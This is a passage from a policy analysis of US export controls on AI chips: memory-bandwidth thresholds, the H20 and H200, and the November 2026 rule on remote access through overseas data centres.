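IFP had suggested two ways to write such a rule. BIS could control every data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if sold separately, or it could add a limit on memory bandwidth to the existing limits on TPP and performance density.

The packaging rule would have caught the H20, and BIS could have written it quickly because it had already defined which HBM it controls. BIS already treats packaged HBM as a warning sign elsewhere. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chip factories must check customers' designs for HBM and for more than 50 billion transistors, to detect attempts to evade the controls. CSET objects that this check works badly for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, because they rarely contain HBM. A packaging rule would similarly miss graphics cards that use GDDR, a cheaper and slower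 type of memory.

A bandwidth limit covers every type of memory, and BIS can adjust it as chips improve. But manufacturers can design chips to fall just below it, as they did with the TPP limit. After the April letters, Nvidia offered China the RTX 6000D, a card with GDDR memory. Tom's Hardware put its bandwidth at about 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit.

The limit worked well on individual chips. The RTX 6000D has about a third of the H20's bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware reported that a grey-market consumer graphics card outperformed the 6000D on some inference tasks at half the price. But a limit on each chip does not cap the total across many chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* raised the objection that Chinese cloud companies could make up for weaker cards by running many in parallel.

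Chinese companies reportedly ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards in October 2026. If the 1,400 GB/s limit applies to these cards, their combined bandwidth would be at most 4.2 million TB/s, about 80% of what the 1.3 million H20s had, for more than twice the money. Spreading large models over more and weaker cards would waste some of that bandwidth, and China may not let the cards in.

A bandwidth limit could also become outdated if KV caches keep shrinking. Processing power would then replace memory bandwidth as the main constraint on running many agents, and TPP would measure inference capacity better than it does now. Using both TPP and bandwidth helps protect against this without assuming that caches will keep shrinking.

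### The January 2026 ceilings

BIS first used memory bandwidth in a published rule when it relaxed its policy on the H200. According to the Federal Register (2026), a chip can get case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. That total covers all DRAM, including HBM and GDDR, inside or outside the processor's package, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

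The ceilings are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bandwidth ceiling doesn't change which of the Nvidia chips in the debate pass. The B300 exceeds both ceilings. The B30A exceeds only the TPP ceiling, and its memory is slower than the H200's, which passes.

The bandwidth ceiling would matter for a chip that combined the H20's processor with the B300's memory. But the rule's other conditions should exclude any such new chip. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and exports of a product cannot exceed half of its American sales. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export quota would be zero.

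The rules do not limit memory capacity, which determines how many copies of a model fit on a server. Exporters only have to report the capacity, and an independent laboratory has to confirm it.

The rule does mention inference. Chinese buyers that rent out their chips must control who uses them, including for "AI model training and inference". A further condition covers only training. Unless BIS agrees, these companies may not share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users the exporter has not disclosed. The rule sets no condition on how many copies of a model an approved user runs.

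### Old chips and weak enforcement

Better thresholds can slow the growth of China's inference capacity but cannot reduce it. China keeps the chips it already has, and, as Somala acknowledged, older chips in scattered clusters can still run models.

Enforcement has also been weak. IFP listed several failures in April 2025:

- Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors, from TSMC.
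- The American plan to restrict HBM leaked nearly six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.
- The US government had no effective way to track chips after export, and smuggling networks had grown up as a result.

These failures are a good reason to doubt that China will go without any particular chip, but less reason to doubt that a bandwidth limit would have worked on the H20, which Nvidia was selling openly and in large numbers. Nvidia complied when the government required a licence in April 2025, and smugglers would have had to move hundreds of thousands of chips to replace the blocked sales.

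IFP recommends tracking chips through location verification. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them. This is precise enough to show whether a chip has left the country it is supposed to be in, and it needs no new hardware. IFP cites an IAPS estimate that such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Smugglers could disconnect their chips, but investigators could then focus on the chips that had stopped replying.

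Location verification would not detect rentals. If a data centre in Malaysia runs agents for a company in Beijing, the chips are still where their owner said they would be.

### Running researchers from another country

A copy of an automated AI researcher can work for a Chinese laboratory from a server anywhere in the world. About 5,000 H20s can run 35,000 copies, which together would generate some 1.5 million tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is six megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection can carry. The copies also have to receive material to read, but text takes up so little space that an office connection would be enough.

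Companies can rent chips for training as well as inference, but few data centres can supply enough for a large training run. A laboratory can, however, spread its copies of an automated researcher over many small data centres in several countries.

For years, US export law did not cover such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

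The rules therefore treated owning chips differently from renting them. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to obtain controlled chips for its own data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But the same company could rent the same chips from a foreign owner without a licence.

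Rentals also made diversion harder to spot, because a foreign data centre had a legitimate reason to buy more chips than its local customers needed. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have ended up in China.

### The November 2026 rule

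The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position on rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work.

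The rule has two main requirements:

- **Data centres serving Chinese companies.** Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China or another embargoed country more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total.
- **Shipments to five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

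The data-centre requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. Operators that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

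The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. This exemption may be hard to police, because the chips used to recommend videos can also run agents.

Johnson quotes a passage in which the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) But the licence requirement does not depend on what customers do with the chips, apart from an exemption for recommendation systems. A data centre needs a licence whether it trains a Chinese company's models or runs copies of an automated researcher for that company.

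#### What the threshold allows

The threshold is set in TPP, so the number of researcher copies it allows depends on the chip. The table uses the 200-billion-parameter model and the eight-chip servers from the earlier example. For comparison, it also shows how many copies the threshold would allow on H20s, which the rule doesn't cover.

| Chip | Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Researcher copies | Tokens written per second |
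|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 214 | 1,700 | 5,600 | 160,000 |
| H200 | 760 | 3,600 | 8,700 | 300,000 |
| H20 | 5,070 | 20,300 | 35,000 | 1.5 million |

For the same TPP, H20s provide 5.6 times the memory bandwidth of H200s and run four times as many copies. They generate five times as many tokens. This falls to about three times as many when the calculation includes the reading agents do, using the mixture-of-experts model and the recorded rate of cache misses. The threshold is strictest for the B300, partly because its TPP reflects 4-bit speed, which helps little with decode.

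A data centre can therefore run 8,700 copies of the example model on H200s for Chinese companies without a licence. That is close to the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, although OpenAI's model was probably much larger.

Chinese companies could also rent from several data centres. The rule adds data centres together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. Training a model across several sites would almost certainly count as linking them, but running copies of an AI researcher that work separately and exchange only short written results might not. Even then, matching the 890,000 H200s that the January rule may allow would take about 1,170 separate data centres, each just below the threshold.

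#### Whether the rule covers the H20

The November rule does not cover the H20. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre requirement applies to chips in category 3A090 of the US control list, to computers in the matching category 4A090, and to related products. Category 3A090 sets the limits on TPP and performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside it. IFP places the H20 in 3A991 or 4A994, categories for less sensitive products.

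A data centre that used only H20s would therefore need no licence under the rule, no matter how many copies it ran for Chinese companies. The requirement for the five additional countries has the same gap because it also applies only to controlled chips.

The April 2025 letter covers H20s only if they are going to China or another embargoed country, or to a company based in one. If a Malaysian company bought H20s and rented them to a Chinese laboratory, neither the letter nor the rule would clearly require a licence.

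Nvidia sold about 54,000 H20s to one customer outside China in mid-2025. Those chips could run about 378,000 researcher copies in the example, and their total TPP is more than ten times the threshold. Nvidia's accounts contain no evidence that this customer served Chinese companies. The more serious risk is that a manufacturer will design a chip with low TPP and very fast memory for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. BIS could respond with another letter, as it did in April 2025, but many of the chips might already be in use by then.

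### How far the criticism holds

Critics would have been right in 2023 to say that the rules missed inference, which was already a major use of AI chips. According to IFP, Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips. The gap in the rules stayed open for nearly 17 months. By April 2025 China had about a million H20s, enough to run 7 million copies in the example.

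After the April letters, the criticism still applied to the published rules but no longer to sales in China. In both of its 2025 reversals, the government chose to allow sales it had the power to refuse. The H20 already needed a licence when the administration agreed in July to grant one, and the H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. A better measure of inference would therefore not have blocked either sale.

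By December 2026, the main gap in the rules was rentals. BIS could close most of it by adding a limit on total memory bandwidth to the TPP threshold and extending the rule to chips outside 3A090. With a limit of 3,600 TB/s, the bandwidth of about 760 H200s, a data centre could provide Chinese companies with only about 900 H20s without a licence, instead of an unlimited number. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.
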